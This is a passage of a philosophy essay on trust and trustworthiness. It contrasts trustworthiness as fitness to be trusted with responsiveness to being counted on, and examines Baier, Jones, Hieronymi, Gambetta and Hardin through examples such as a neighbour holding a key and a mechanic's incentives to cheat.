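# Two senses of trustworthiness: being someone it is fitting to trust, and responding to being trusted

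## What trust adds to reliance, and two meanings of "trustworthy"

Trust is an attitude that a trustor takes towards a trustee. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, which a person can have even if nobody trusts them, or lack even if many people do. Moral philosophers came late to both subjects. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), searched the tradition for a general account of the morality of trust and found only hints of one. Karen Jones later complained, in the undated draft *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, that philosophers had written a lot about trust but almost nothing about trustworthiness. They have since produced several rival accounts of trustworthiness, and may disagree partly because people use the word "trustworthy" in two ways. Calling someone trustworthy can mean that it is fitting to trust them, roughly as it is fitting to fear something dangerous. It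 can also mean that they respond as one would hope to the fact that someone is counting on them.

A case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote about trust in 1995, shows the difference between the two senses. A woman who has just moved into a neighbourhood gives a neighbour the key to her house. It is fitting to trust him with it if he is the sort of man with whom a key is safe. He responds to her trust if knowing that she is counting on him gives him, in his own eyes, a reason to look after the key. A good neighbour might be trustworthy in both senses, but the two need not rest on the same facts. Perhaps anybody's key would have been safe with him before she arrived, because other people's houses do not interest him. Or perhaps he is not especially scrupulous, but decides to deserve her trust once she has given him the key.

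### Reliance and betrayal

Both questions assume that the woman does more than rely on her neighbour. Most philosophers of trust now use "reliance" to mean building one's plans on the supposition that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. The definition goes back to Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that to rely on something happening he need only plan on its happening, without being certain of it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*). If the woman goes away for a week and leaves her key next door, she is relying on the neighbour, whatever doubts she has about him. Reliance is also more than expectation, since people expect many things that their plans don't depend on. Jones defines counting on something as building an expectation into a plan when one would be worse off if the expectation failed.

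People can rely on almost anything. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn cold suddenly and on a chair not to collapse. Most philosophers who work on trust would deny that anyone trusts the weather or the chair. Pettit (2004) treats trust as one kind of reliance, and claims "some theoretical license" for using the two words so strictly.

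Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from other kinds of reliance, and most of the dispute starts from a test of Baier's. She looked at what happens when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Baier writes, "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." The test also separates trust from reliance on people whose conduct matters a great deal to us. Customers may have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned the food on its shelves, and they may rely on fear of the new security guards to keep poisoners away. These customers still rely on other people, but in Baier's view they no longer trust them.

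Her explanation was that a trustor relies on the other person's good will, rather than on their habits, fear or self-interest. This accounts for the sense of betrayal, since someone who fails us may have shown that the good will was missing. But it has proved hard to defend the claim that good will is what trust adds to reliance. As Holton pointed out, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. People also seem able to trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well. The test of betrayal may have exceptions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses therapeutic trust, which a trustor extends to someone not yet thought trustworthy in the hope of making them so. Parents who lend a teenager the car half expecting misuse are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed when it happens.

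Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by the trustor's attitude. To trust someone, he says, is to rely on them from a "participant stance", which means treating them as a person responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

Katherine Hawley objected, as the Stanford entry reports, that people often take this stance where trust is not involved. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, while knowing that she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them. Hawley thinks the missing element is a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who regularly eats the leftovers is relying on the colleague's bad judgement of quantities, and has no grounds for complaint on a day when there are none. But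 if the two now eat together and have discussed tomorrow's lunch, so that the colleague has in effect made a commitment, the companion can reasonably expect an apology if there is no food to share.

A minority doubts that trust adds any single ingredient to reliance. On what Jones calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone is judging that relying on them carries little risk, and these views do not distinguish trust from reliance. Paul Faulkner allows for two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other person will come through, and it can only be disappointed. Affective trust includes the expectation that they ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and it can be betrayed. A different doubt is whether trust involves reliance at all. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* starts from the puzzle that reliance responds to practical reasons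 and trust does not. The new resident may be an example. If her plumber is coming on Tuesday and only one neighbour is at home, she has an excellent practical reason to leave the key with that neighbour, but the reason does not by itself make her trust him.

Despite these disagreements, Baier's observation holds in ordinary cases, whatever the right explanation is. If the woman comes home to an empty house, she may have a complaint against the neighbour that she could not have against a faulty lock. But the disagreements do affect what "trustworthy" can mean. If trusting were only predicting, a trustworthy person would be a predictable one, and the lock and the neighbour could be trustworthy in the same sense.

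### Trusting someone with something

The resident trusts her neighbour with a key but may well not trust him with her children. For this reason, most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B in domain D, where D is a range of matters such as childcare or medical advice. Russell Hardin instead fills the third place with an action (A trusts B to do X), and Baier fills it with something A cares about (A trusts B with C).

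In Baier's version, people trust because nobody can look after everything they value alone. They need other people's help with their health, reputation and children, and with goods that exist only in company, such as conversation and chamber music. Anyone who can help look after these things can also damage them. To trust someone is therefore to entrust them with something one values, letting them close enough to harm it while being confident that they will not.

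The trustee therefore has some discretion, since looking after something means judging what it needs. Baier remarks that even a child sent to post a letter may have to use judgment, because mailboxes in Washington are sealed on Inauguration Day. It also follows that a well-meaning trustee can do too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kindly she meant it. Similarly, a neighbour who lets himself in to reorganise the kitchen has failed as the keeper of a key.

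Baier conceded that the three-place form fits some cases awkwardly. When she walks into deserted library stacks and judges the few people there harmless, it is hard to say what she is trusting them to do. She is not quite trusting them to leave her alone, because she would be grateful to a stranger who shoved her out of the path of falling books.

Others deny that the three-place form is basic. Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task or a domain. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, noting that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for one thing or another. Hawley instead starts from the three-place form and treats trusting a person in general as relying on them to meet whatever commitments they may have. We need not settle which form comes first, since a woman's trust in a man she has only just met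 is clearly limited to a domain. His trustworthiness is then limited in the same way, so he may be trustworthy for her with keys but not with plants.

### Two senses of "trustworthy"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "trustworthy" in what it calls a thin sense, on which "X is trustworthy for me just in case I can trust X". Here "can" means that trust in X would be well placed, not that I am psychologically able to trust X. Otherwise, everybody would be trustworthy for a sufficiently gullible person. This is the fittingness sense, in which calling the neighbour trustworthy means that trusting him in this domain is fitting. Evidence can justify trust that isn't fitting. If a man with glowing references robs the woman, the references justified her trust even though he was never trustworthy.

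Calling the neighbour trustworthy in this sense reveals very little about what he is like. He must be competent and willing to do what the woman trusts him to do. Baier, Hawley and Hardin could all accept this thin formula while disagreeing about whether he must also be willing for the right sort of reason. Baier thinks he needs good will, Hawley thinks he needs a commitment that he keeps from whatever motive, and Hardin thinks he needs an interest of his own in serving the woman's interests.

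The other sense, which this report calls the responsiveness sense, is more specific. The Stanford entry describes a family of theories that it calls trust-responsive. On these theories, a trustworthy person responds appropriately to the reason for acting that arises when someone is counting on them, which means finding that reason compelling. The trustor expects that the "manifest fact" of her reliance, a phrase the entry quotes from Victoria McGeer and Pettit, will weigh with the trustee. Reliance is manifest when the trustee knows about it and knows that the trustor means them to know.

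The entry warns against reading this as a claim about motives, with "because she is counting on me" replacing Baier's good will. A man may find the woman's reliance on him a compelling reason out of kindness, conscientiousness, love or a sense of duty, and any of these motives is enough. Indifference and ill will are excluded, because an indifferent man is unlikely to see her reliance as a reason at all.

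The responsiveness sense also requires something the thin formula does not: the trustee must be aware that someone is counting on them, since nobody can respond to reliance they know nothing about. Baier thought that much everyday trust goes unnoticed by the people who receive it. Passengers who fall asleep on trains trust the strangers beside them not to take advantage, and the strangers may never think about it. If this is well-placed trust, the fittingness sense covers cases that the responsiveness sense seems to leave out.

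Philosophers use "trustworthiness" in different senses. In 1995 Pettit reserved the word for admirable traits of character, and contrasted it with "trust-responsiveness", a disposition, arising from a desire for other people's good opinion, to prove reliable when trusted. On this usage, a man who looks after the key because he wants to be well thought of is trust-responsive without being trustworthy. Jones, by contrast, defends an account of trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that another person is counting on you. The Stanford entry lists later work by McGeer and Pettit among the trust-responsive theories of trustworthiness, although Pettit had earlier separated the two ideas. Trustworthiness can also mean a virtue, a settled trait that someone shows towards people generally. Nancy Nyquist Potter calls this "full" trustworthiness, and it is the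 thick sense that the Stanford entry contrasts with its thin one.

"Trustworthy" may have two meanings, as "sound" does when applied to an argument and to a sleeper. If so, someone who calls the neighbour trustworthy because the key is safe with him does not contradict someone who denies it because the woman's trust doesn't move him. Or the word may have a single meaning, fit to be trusted, and responsiveness, good will and commitment may be competing theories of what a person must be like to be trustworthy. Then the two speakers do contradict each other, and at most one of them is right.

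Jones plainly intends a theory of trustworthiness. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* starts from the premise that trust is a fitting response to trustworthiness and argues from there that responsiveness is the core of trustworthiness. Pettit's 1995 usage counts against this theory, since he needed a separate word for a disposition that he thought a person could have without being trustworthy. Neither author's choice of words settles the matter. We can sensibly say that the woman's trust moves the neighbour and then ask whether trusting him is fitting, if only because a man deeply moved by her trust may still lose keys. But such a question can make sense even if the theory is true, just as people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O. Better evidence for two meanings would be a case in which everyone agreed on the facts about the neighbour, including his competence, and still said both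 that he was trustworthy and that he wasn't, without feeling that anything was left to argue about.

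## Trustworthiness as what makes trust fitting

The fittingness sense of "trustworthy" depends on the idea that an attitude can fit or fail to fit its object. Jones takes this idea from philosophical work on the emotions. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she compares trust with fear and shame. Someone who fears a bull represents it as dangerous, and the fear fits if the bull is dangerous. Shame fits what is shameful, and trust, she claims, fits trustworthy people. Such attitudes can be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can be true or false, even if they are not beliefs.

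Meriting an attitude is different from causing it. Confidence tricksters, for example, are very good at causing trust without meriting it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson make the same distinction about humour in *Rational Sentimentalism*. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they hold that a joke is funny if amusement is the correct response to it, which is not the same as its making people laugh.

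D'Arms and Jacobson also separate fit from moral approval. In a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical", they warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is morally proper with whether it is accurate. It may be wrong to laugh at a racist joke, but that does not show that the joke isn't funny. They use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring whether a feeling fits from whether it is morally right to have it.

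It is easy to commit the fallacy about trust by treating moral reasons for or against trusting someone as evidence of whether the trust is fitting. A bank robber's trust in his getaway driver may well be fitting, because she drives superbly and will wait for him. It would be better if he trusted nobody and didn't rob the bank, but that doesn't count against her as a getaway driver. Similarly, a man may feel that it would be unkind not to trust his brother, who is just out of prison, with the till of the family shop. He may be right, but that isn't evidence of what his brother will do with the till. Moral facts about the trustee, however, can be relevant. If trust represents someone as having integrity, then their dishonesty bears directly on whether trust in them is fitting.

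An attitude's usefulness, like its morality, is a poor guide to whether it is fitting. If someone offers a woman £1,000 to be afraid of a spaniel, she has an excellent reason to fear it, but her fear would still not be fitting, because the spaniel is harmless.

### Three verdicts on one act of trust

In the example of the new resident and her key, suppose that her neighbour once went to prison for burglary but has since become scrupulous about other people's property. She knows about the burglary but not about the change. She is going away, a pipe in her kitchen has started to leak, and he is the only person nearby who could let a plumber in.

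Trusting him would be fitting, since he is able and willing to look after the key. Her only evidence is the conviction, which does not support trusting him. Handing over the key may still be the best thing to do, all things considered, if she owns little worth stealing and a flood would be expensive. If her sister's jewellery is in the house, handing over the key is probably not worth the risk, although neither his character nor her evidence about it has changed. If he were instead a thief with glowing references, her evidence would support trusting him, but trusting him would not be fitting.

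The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides these verdicts slightly differently. It calls trust "well-grounded" when the trustee is in fact trustworthy, which is the verdict of fit. It calls trust "justified" when trusting is rational, which covers both of the other verdicts. The rationality can be "truth-directed", because the trustor has good reason to think the trustee trustworthy, or "end-directed", because of what trusting achieves. For example, patients in an emergency room might be rational to trust the doctors because trust keeps them calm when they can control very little.

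The entry's further claim that well-grounded trust eliminates the danger of trusting seems too strong. The reformed burglar might lose the key when his own house burns down, and trusting him would still have been fitting. Jones allows for such cases, since she expects trustworthy people either to do what they are trusted to do or to have a good excuse. Good luck does not make trust fitting either. If a would-be thief spends the whole week in bed with flu, the key is safe with him, but he is not trustworthy.

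Jones argues that trust can be fitting without being justified. A woman who has no evidence about her neighbour, and no other good reason to trust him, is unjustified in trusting him even if he deserves it. Jones takes no position on whether people can ever be justified in trusting the untrustworthy, but she denies that the link between trust and trustworthiness rules it out. She suspects that philosophers have been slow to treat the two concepts as a pair because they feared being committed to a stricter view like Hardin's. Hardin holds that trust is a belief, and that it is rational only when it rests on evidence that the other person is trustworthy.

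### Trusting for the sake of the benefits

The leaking pipe gives the woman a reason to hand her neighbour her key, but Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that no one can fully trust another person for a reason like this.

Hieronymi starts from an exercise that Holton used to support the opposite view. In some drama classes, a student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her round, and then falls backwards for them to catch. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is very uncertain that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that two different things might be going on. The student may conclude that they will catch her and let herself fall. If she is still afraid, her fear is like a fear of the dark, and she can disown it. Alternatively, she may reach no conclusion and fall anyway, because the class needs to build trust or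 because refusing would hurt people's feelings. In that case her fear is reasonable. Hieronymi calls the confident fall "full-fledged trust" and the doubtful one "entrusting".

She thinks that entrusting is not enough for trust. Suppose a woman has arranged to meet a man at a restaurant to plan an event. She then learns that his friends are celebrating a promotion that night at his favourite restaurant, and begins to doubt that he will turn up, but goes anyway. When he arrives and hears about her doubts, he is unlikely to be impressed that she overcame them, and could fairly complain that she didn't trust him.

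An example about secrets supports the same conclusion. If a woman tells a friend a secret, confident that he will keep it, and he repeats it, her secret is out and she also loses her faith in him. If she doubted him all along and told him for the sake of the friendship, she can console herself that she never quite believed he would keep quiet. The harm and the wrong may be the same in both cases, but he betrays less trust in the second.

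The argument's next premise is that to trust someone fully to do something, one must believe that they will do it. Nobody can believe something for reasons they think have no bearing on whether it is true. The benefits of trusting someone have no bearing on whether that person will do what they are trusted to do. So nobody can fully trust another person for the sake of the benefits.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about belief, which Hieronymi explains by treating belief as the settling of a question. If the woman asks whether her neighbour will look after the key, and finds the case for "yes" convincing, she believes that he will. If she asks whether it would be useful to trust him, and finds the case for that convincing, she believes only that trusting him would be useful. She may also wish that she trusted him, or decide to act as though she did. Hieronymi calls considerations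 about the usefulness of trust "self-referential reasons" for trust. They are examples of what philosophers call the wrong kind of reason, a phrase she used as the title of a 2005 paper. The £1,000 for fearing the spaniel is another example.

Holton can reject the first premise, since he does not think trusting someone requires believing that they will come through. He even thinks people can decide to trust a friend to speak sincerely, and come to believe what she tells them as a result. Hieronymi thinks a belief formed this way is unstable. Suppose a friend is accused of making a serious mistake at work and says she is innocent. A colleague who knew that he believed her only because he had decided to be loyal would also know that his belief had no support and, if rational, would lose it.

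Hieronymi's argument is more convincing about believing what people say than about lending a key. Lending a key is an action, and she agrees that good effects can justify such an action even when confidence would be unjustified. She also admits that people ordinarily use "trust" to cover entrusting, and presents her stricter notion as a refinement of that usage. Much of the disagreement about the key is therefore about what to call the woman's decision. Both sides can accept that the leak gives the woman a good reason to hand over the key without giving her more confidence in the man who takes it.

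The Stanford entry contrasts Hieronymi's view with a different reply from Victoria McGeer. If therapeutic trust works as people hope, trusting affects what the trustee will do, so the trust can be rational in the truth-directed way. But this reply covers only benefits that come from a change in the trustee. It doesn't cover a patient's calm, for example, which may be very good without making her surgeon more skilful.

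Even if Holton is right and the woman can trust her neighbour because of the leak, the leak does not make him trustworthy. The benefits of trusting someone might be reasons to trust them, or only reasons to act as if one did, but they do not make trust fitting in either case.

### Is the definition circular?

If "trustworthy" means only "meriting trust", we learn very little from the definition until someone explains what trust is. If trust is then defined as the attitude that fits trustworthy people, the two definitions are circular, and someone who began with neither concept could not learn either from them.

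The same worry arises for any theory that explains a value through the attitude that fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* contrasts such theories with robust realism, on which values exist independently of human responses, like the size and shape of a tennis ball. Danger looks like a good case for the realist, since an avalanche can be likely to kill people whether or not anyone fears it. We can also recognise fear by the racing heart and the urge to run away, without first thinking about danger, so we can say without difficulty that fear fits the dangerous. Trust has no obvious equivalent of the racing heart. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a belief, an emotion or a stance, so explaining trustworthiness through trust means explaining one disputed thing through another.

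Jones avoids the circle by using the link between trust and trustworthiness as a constraint on theories of both, rather than as a definition of either. She argues that any account of one has to match the account of the other, so a thin account of one cannot go with a thick account of the other.

Suppose that trust is thick, consisting of optimism about someone's good will and competence, while trustworthiness is thin, requiring only a state of mind sufficient to get the job done. A neighbour who looks after the key only because he is afraid of the woman's brother would then be trustworthy. But it would not be fitting for her to trust him, because she would be crediting him with good will that he does not have.

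The reverse combination has a different fault. Suppose that trustworthiness requires integrity, while trust is merely the expectation of a good outcome. The woman's expectation about the neighbour is accurate if he has integrity, but it would be just as accurate if he were only frightened. Jones concludes that people who trust in this way would be recognising something less than trustworthiness, such as reliability. She wants trust to be not only accurate but also the attitude in which people recognise trustworthiness for what it is. A critic could agree that trust should be accurate but reject this further requirement.

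The constraint affects whether "trustworthy" has two meanings. Jones thinks that to trust someone is to expect them to be moved directly and favourably by the thought that you are counting on them. If Jones is right, it is fitting to trust only people whom that thought would move in this way. The responsiveness sense would then be a theory of what makes someone fitting to trust, rather than a second meaning of the word.

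Hieronymi leans in a similar direction, in a suggestion she calls very sketchy. She notices that someone who believes a friend after calculating how likely she is to tell the truth is treating her like a good thermometer. To explain what a more trusting belief would rest on, Hieronymi compares it to the way people know their own plans. Someone who expects to be at a lecture tomorrow does not usually infer this from evidence about their own habits. They think of their reasons for going and take it for granted that they will act on them. Likewise, a trustor might base her expectation on the trustee's reasons for acting, especially the reason her reliance gives him, while taking his trustworthiness for granted.

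If trust is just a forecast, however, then reliability is enough to make it fitting, and responsiveness to trust is one of many things that can make a person reliable. The pairing constraint does not settle which of these views is right, because thick trust is consistent with thick trustworthiness and thin trust with thin trustworthiness, so Jones needs a separate argument against the thin pair.

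### Gambetta and the thin account

In 1988 the social scientist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a certain level of subjective probability". This is the trustor's estimate of how likely another person or group is to perform an action that affects what she does herself. She makes the estimate before she can monitor the action. Gambetta wrote that when we call someone trustworthy, we imply that they are likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least does not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them.

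Gambetta's definition contains no formula for how high the probability must be, but an expected value calculation shows how the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose the woman gains £10 from leaving the key next door if the neighbour looks after it, and loses £190 if he robs her. If *p* is the probability that he looks after the key, her expected gain is 10*p* − 190(1 − *p*) pounds, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.95. If the house were nearly empty and a robbery would cost her only £10, any probability above 0.5 would be enough.

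A neighbour with a 0.8 probability of not stealing would then be trustworthy with the key to the empty house and untrustworthy with the key to the full one, even though he is equally likely to steal from both. This is a strange thing to say about him. The calculation is about whether giving him the key is worthwhile, and the case of the reformed burglar suggests that whether he deserves trust is a separate question. Gambetta's account seems to treat the two questions as one.

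The account also places no restriction on why the trustee acts, and in this it resembles a much older view. According to *Risk and Trust*, Thomas Hobbes used "trust" to mean rational confidence that others will cooperate in return, where a powerful authority safeguards their cooperation by force. On this view, Baier's shoppers, who relied on security guards to frighten off poisoners, could be said to trust their fellow customers after all.

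Jones objects that a concept this broad is useless. Fear, habit, vanity, virtue, self-interest and good will can all lead a man to look after a key, and on the thin account any of them makes him trustworthy with keys. If we learn that he is trustworthy in this sense, we learn only that he is apt to look after keys, which is just the definition, and not why he does it. Jones adds that there can be no theory of how to promote trustworthiness if trustworthy people have nothing in common. Finally, thin trustworthiness leaves out the trustor. It relates a man only to a deed, which he may do without responding to the woman's dependence on him.

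In a note, Jones concedes that risk-assessment accounts of trust do better, since they pick out something that supports generalisations and helps to explain what people do. She objects to the thin account of trustworthiness that is paired with them. She holds that both accounts in a pair must be useful, so the failure of one is enough for her to reject the other.

Someone defending the thin account might use Jones's own analogy against her. Dangerous things are at least as varied as reliable neighbours. Cliffs, vipers and faulty wiring have little in common except that they are likely to hurt people, yet "dangerous" is a useful word because people need to know what to avoid. "Trustworthy" is useful in the same way, because people need to know whom they can leave a key with. It is also possible to reduce danger and promote reliability despite this variety, though different cases call for different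 measures, such as a fence for a cliff or an electrician for faulty wiring. Penalties might keep one neighbour honest, while another needs only to know that somebody is counting on him.

Jones could answer that we already have the word "reliable" for this purpose. She thinks we need a further concept because people, unlike rivers, can take into account that someone is counting on them. The thin theorist may deny that there is a further concept and say that "trustworthy" is what we call reliable people. But he must then explain why the woman can complain about a thieving neighbour and not about a faulty lock. He might say, correctly, that theft wrongs people whether or not they trusted the thief. This explanation is less convincing when the trustee had no prior duty and made no promise, as when a friend knows that someone is counting on his help and doesn't bother to turn up.

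A thin theorist can also treat motives as evidence. To judge whether her key will still be safe next year, the woman needs to know why it is safe now. If her neighbour keeps it safe only because he is afraid of her brother, it may stop being safe when her brother moves away. His motive then affects how likely he is to keep the key safe, but it is not part of what "trustworthy" means. This may be the best defence of the thin account, because it explains why people care so much about motives without changing the definition.

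Gambetta himself later looked more closely at the trustee, in a chapter of *Trust in Society* that he wrote with Michael Bacharach on trustworthiness and people's capacity to detect it in others. A trustor who has to decide before the trustee acts can only look for signs of what the trustee is already like. So a thin theorist who wants to explain how people make these judgements needs an account of which motives make someone reliable, and which of those motives will last when circumstances change.

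## Hardin: trustworthiness as encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that much ordinary trustworthiness comes from people wanting to keep their relationships going. He set out this view in "Trustworthiness" (1996) and in the book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). If the new resident's neighbour enjoys her company, or hopes that she will feed his cat in August, he has a reason of his own to look after her key, because he would lose these benefits if the relationship ended. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from the first page of Hardin's book: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests."

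On Hardin's definition, encapsulated interest requires the neighbour to take the woman's interests into account because he values their relationship. It is not enough that they happen to want the same thing. Suppose he wants no burglaries in the street only because they would lower the price of his own house. He and the woman both want her house to be safe, but he does not want it to be safe in order to stay on good terms with her. Hardin's requirement also separates trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his walk, but he didn't take it to stay on good terms with them.

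The neighbour needn't take up all of the woman's interests. Hardin only sometimes restricts his account to the interests that the trustor is counting on the trustee to serve, and Jones points out in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that he should always do so. A neighbour who wants to stay friends with the woman should look after her key, but he would risk the friendship if he also took charge of her savings and her love life.

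Hardin's view falls between two others that *Probing the Links Between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion* describes. Some social scientists think that outside pressures, such as contracts and courts, are enough to produce trust. Others, like Baier, look for good will, which means caring about the trustor for her own sake. Hardin's trustee has an incentive that comes from the relationship itself, so he needs no court to make him behave and no concern for the trustor beyond what she contributes to his life.

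Some incentives are too crude to count as grounds for trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Hardin's example of holding a gun to someone's head. The gunman knows that his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but Hardin denies that he trusts her. According to Farrell, this is because the gunman is too certain of her interests for trust to be relevant. The definition also suggests another reason, that the victim does not want the relationship to continue.

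It is less clear how much Hardin meant the account to cover. The passage in InterPARES Trust calls encapsulated interest "one of the most important and commonplace" reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which allows for other reasons. His critics usually treat it as his definition of trustworthiness. A theory of one common kind of trustworthiness can admit exceptions that would refute a definition.

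### Trust as a belief about the trustee

Hardin holds that to trust someone is to believe they are trustworthy. Given his account of trustworthiness, trust is therefore a belief about what is in the other person's interest, which is how *Finding Trust in Government* presents his position. The woman's trust in her neighbour is correct if and only if he has an interest in looking after her key. If he is charming and attentive but secretly about to emigrate, her trust is incorrect, though her evidence may justify it.

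This lets Hardin easily avoid the circularity that threatened the fittingness sense. He starts with interests, defines trustworthiness in terms of them, and then defines trust as the belief that someone is trustworthy. His accounts of trust and trustworthiness also match, as Jones thinks they must.

It follows that only evidence about the neighbour can make it rational to trust him. The leaking pipe is a good reason to give him the key but no reason to believe that he wants to stay on good terms with the woman. In Hardin's view, trusting for such reasons is a mistake, which Jones compares to Pascal's wager, where the rewards of believing in God are supposed to be a reason to believe. Hieronymi reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Hardin would say that parents who lend a car to an unreliable teenager, hoping to make him more responsible, are only acting as if they trusted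 him.

### How much future a trustee needs

The prospect of future dealings can keep someone honest. In an example that isn't Hardin's own, a woman takes her van to the same mechanic every month. He makes £10 each time if he does the work honestly. If he charges her for a part he never fitted, he makes £40, but she finds out and never comes back.

The mechanic values £10 next month at less than £10 now, partly because he is impatient and partly because the woman might move away. Let *d* be his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which he multiplies the value of a payment for each month he has to wait. Staying honest indefinitely is then worth

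10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*).

Cheating now is worth 40. Honesty is worth at least as much if 10/(1 − *d*) is at least 40, that is, if *d* is at least 0.75.

Suppose he values a certain payment next month at 95% of the same payment today, and the woman has a 90% chance of still being a customer. Then *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and honesty is worth about £69 to him. If her chance of staying falls to 75%, honesty is worth only about £35, and he does better to cheat, even if he is as patient and fond of money as before.

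The size of the temptation matters too. If a false repair would bring in £100 rather than £40, *d* would have to be at least 0.9. A mechanic might therefore be trustworthy with an oil change and untrustworthy with a new engine. This is easier to accept than the similar conclusion that Gambetta's account seemed to imply about the neighbour, because the larger sum gives the mechanic himself a stronger motive to cheat.

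The example so far assumes that the woman always discovers the fraud, but most people know very little about engines. Let *q* be the chance that she notices each false charge, and suppose that a dishonest mechanic goes on cheating until she does. Honesty then pays only if *d* is at least 3/(3 + *q*). This is about 0.86 if she notices half the false charges, and about 0.97 if she notices one in ten. If she never notices, the future of their relationship gives him no reason to be honest, however long it is likely to last.

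A known ending causes a different problem. Suppose both of them know she will sell the van after the December service. In December the mechanic can make £10 honestly or £40 by cheating, and he has no January business to lose. He will cheat, so she should go elsewhere in December. But then he has nothing to lose by cheating in November, so she should go elsewhere in November as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so she should not go to him even once. It assumes that both care only about these payoffs, that both reason this way, and that each knows the other does. These are strong assumptions, but the example shows why it matters that most relationships have no known end date.

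If only the mechanic knows that the van is for sale, he can do better. Cheating this month is worth £40, while being honest this month and cheating next month is worth 10 + 40*d*. Waiting is worth more whenever *d* is above 0.75, the same threshold as before. A mechanic patient enough to be honest in a relationship with no fixed end will therefore wait until the final visit to cheat. Until then, his customer sees what she would see if he were honest.

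### Trifonov and the army's money

Hardin begins his book with a relationship from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* that ends in this way. As *From Trust to Trustworthiness* retells it, an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov use army funds for their own profit, an arrangement that suits them both until the officer's posting ends. Trifonov then refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

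The example is useful because little apart from future profit could have kept Trifonov honest. The officer could hardly take him to court, or even complain to other merchants, without admitting that he had lent out the army's money. Trifonov had an interest in repaying a loan while he could expect another, but that interest disappeared once the officer had no more money to lend.

On Hardin's account, therefore, the officer's trust was correct if Trifonov would still have an interest in future loans when repayment was due, and incorrect about the loan that was outstanding when the posting ended. Trifonov need not have become greedier in the meantime. He no longer had anything to gain by repaying, and the officer mistakenly went on expecting him to.

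Jones thinks the story counts against Hardin. She accepts that Hardin's trustee pays attention to the trustor, and that self-interest might seem to be only a background motive for responding to the trustor. But she argues that self-interest cannot support a genuine response to someone's dependence. A frightened man may keep careful track of what a bully expects of him, but only so that he can avoid being hurt. If he learned that the bully would not punish him this time, he would no longer have a reason to do what the bully expected. Similarly, Trifonov treated the officer's expectations as a "marker" for what would profit him. When the posting ended, the officer still depended on him for the money, but this made no difference to what Trifonov did.

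Hardin and Jones can agree that Trifonov was untrustworthy at the end, but they disagree about the years in which he paid. If trusting him meant believing that he had an interest in paying, the officer's trust was correct in those years. If it meant expecting him to be moved by the thought that the officer was counting on him, the trust was never fitting, even when the money came back on time. The story doesn't settle which account of trust is right, but it does show that a long record of repayment is consistent with either.

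A defender of Hardin could reply that Trifonov is unusually mercenary, and that people can value a relationship for more than the money it brings them. If the neighbour values the woman's friendship for its own sake, he can't have what he wants and also let her down whenever it suits him, because part of being her friend is not doing that. He may also go on caring about her after she moves away. This reply makes encapsulated interest look much more attractive, but in making it the defender may concede Jones's point. She thinks that a good friend treats the fact that someone is counting on him as a reason in itself, whatever explains why he does so. If the neighbour is like this, his friendship is what makes him trustworthy, and calling it an interest of his adds little.

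Jones thinks that a similar objection applies to Pettit, who appeals to the desire for other people's good opinion.

### The employer who treats women well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection, about an employer who treats his female employees reasonably well because he wants them to stay so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified by their employer, but they don't know about the daydreams, so he can ignore that interest without losing them. He encapsulates enough of their other interests to keep the relationship going, and the entry concludes that he is therefore trustworthy on Hardin's account. The women would surely not consider him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

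Hardin has a partial answer. The women trust their employer with particular things, such as paying their wages and judging their work fairly. If they are also counting on him not to regard them as sexual objects, he is failing to serve an interest they rely on him to serve, and Hardin can call him untrustworthy in that respect. The employer is then like the mechanic whose customer never notices the false charges. His wish to keep the relationship gives him no reason to serve an interest he can neglect undetected.

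This answer doesn't deal with the wages. The employer pays them reliably because he wants the women to stay, which is the kind of motive Hardin's account requires. Hardin can call him trustworthy as a paymaster and still think badly of him, much as a bank robber can have a trustworthy getaway driver. On the entry's view, he would be merely reliable, because his reason for treating the women well matters to whether he is trustworthy. The case is persuasive partly because his motive is so unpleasant. An employer who paid people on time only to avoid the trouble of replacing them would also be acting from self-interest, but many people would call him trustworthy about pay. The case is therefore better evidence that some interests in continuing a relationship are not enough for trustworthiness than that self-interest is never enough.

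### Trust between people who know little about each other

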